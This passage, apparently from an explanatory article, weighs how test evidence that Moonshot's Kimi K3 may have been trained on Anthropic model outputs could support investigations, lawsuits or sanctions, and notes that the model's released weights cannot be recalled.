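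The result matters for public safety whether or not Moonshot copied anything. Someone who wants to misuse Kimi K3 needs its skills and its lack of refusals, and the testers measured both directly.

### Accusations, sanctions and lawsuits

The evidence from Kimi K3 is a good reason to investigate Moonshot, but it would be a much weaker basis for a lawsuit. A claim for breach of contract has to identify somebody who accepted Anthropic's terms and broke them. Testing the finished model can't identify them, though payment details and request metadata might.

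For a trade secret claim over hidden reasoning, Anthropic would have to show that Moonshot obtained the reasoning improperly. It would help a lot if Kimi K3 repeated long passages of that reasoning word for word, but Panfilov and colleagues found no practical way to get even 16 tokens. If a court could make Moonshot hand over its training data, that would settle more than any of these tests, but an American court seems unlikely to enforce such an order against a company in China.

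Before they impose sanctions, governments can combine a model test with intelligence and the companies' account records. The records and the test are stronger evidence together than separately, because the records show who asked for the text and the test can show that similar text influenced the model. But if the companies choose the candidates, supply the hidden reasoning and identify the accounts, the two kinds of evidence aren't really independent. An outside laboratory could reduce that problem by testing Kimi K3 alongside several models with known teachers, without knowing which model was which.

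All of this happens after the copying. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, eleven days after the release, and Panfilov and colleagues were soon running the model on other companies' servers. Sanctions could still deprive Moonshot of customers or access to chips for its next model, but they couldn't delete the copies of Kimi K3 that others had already downloaded.
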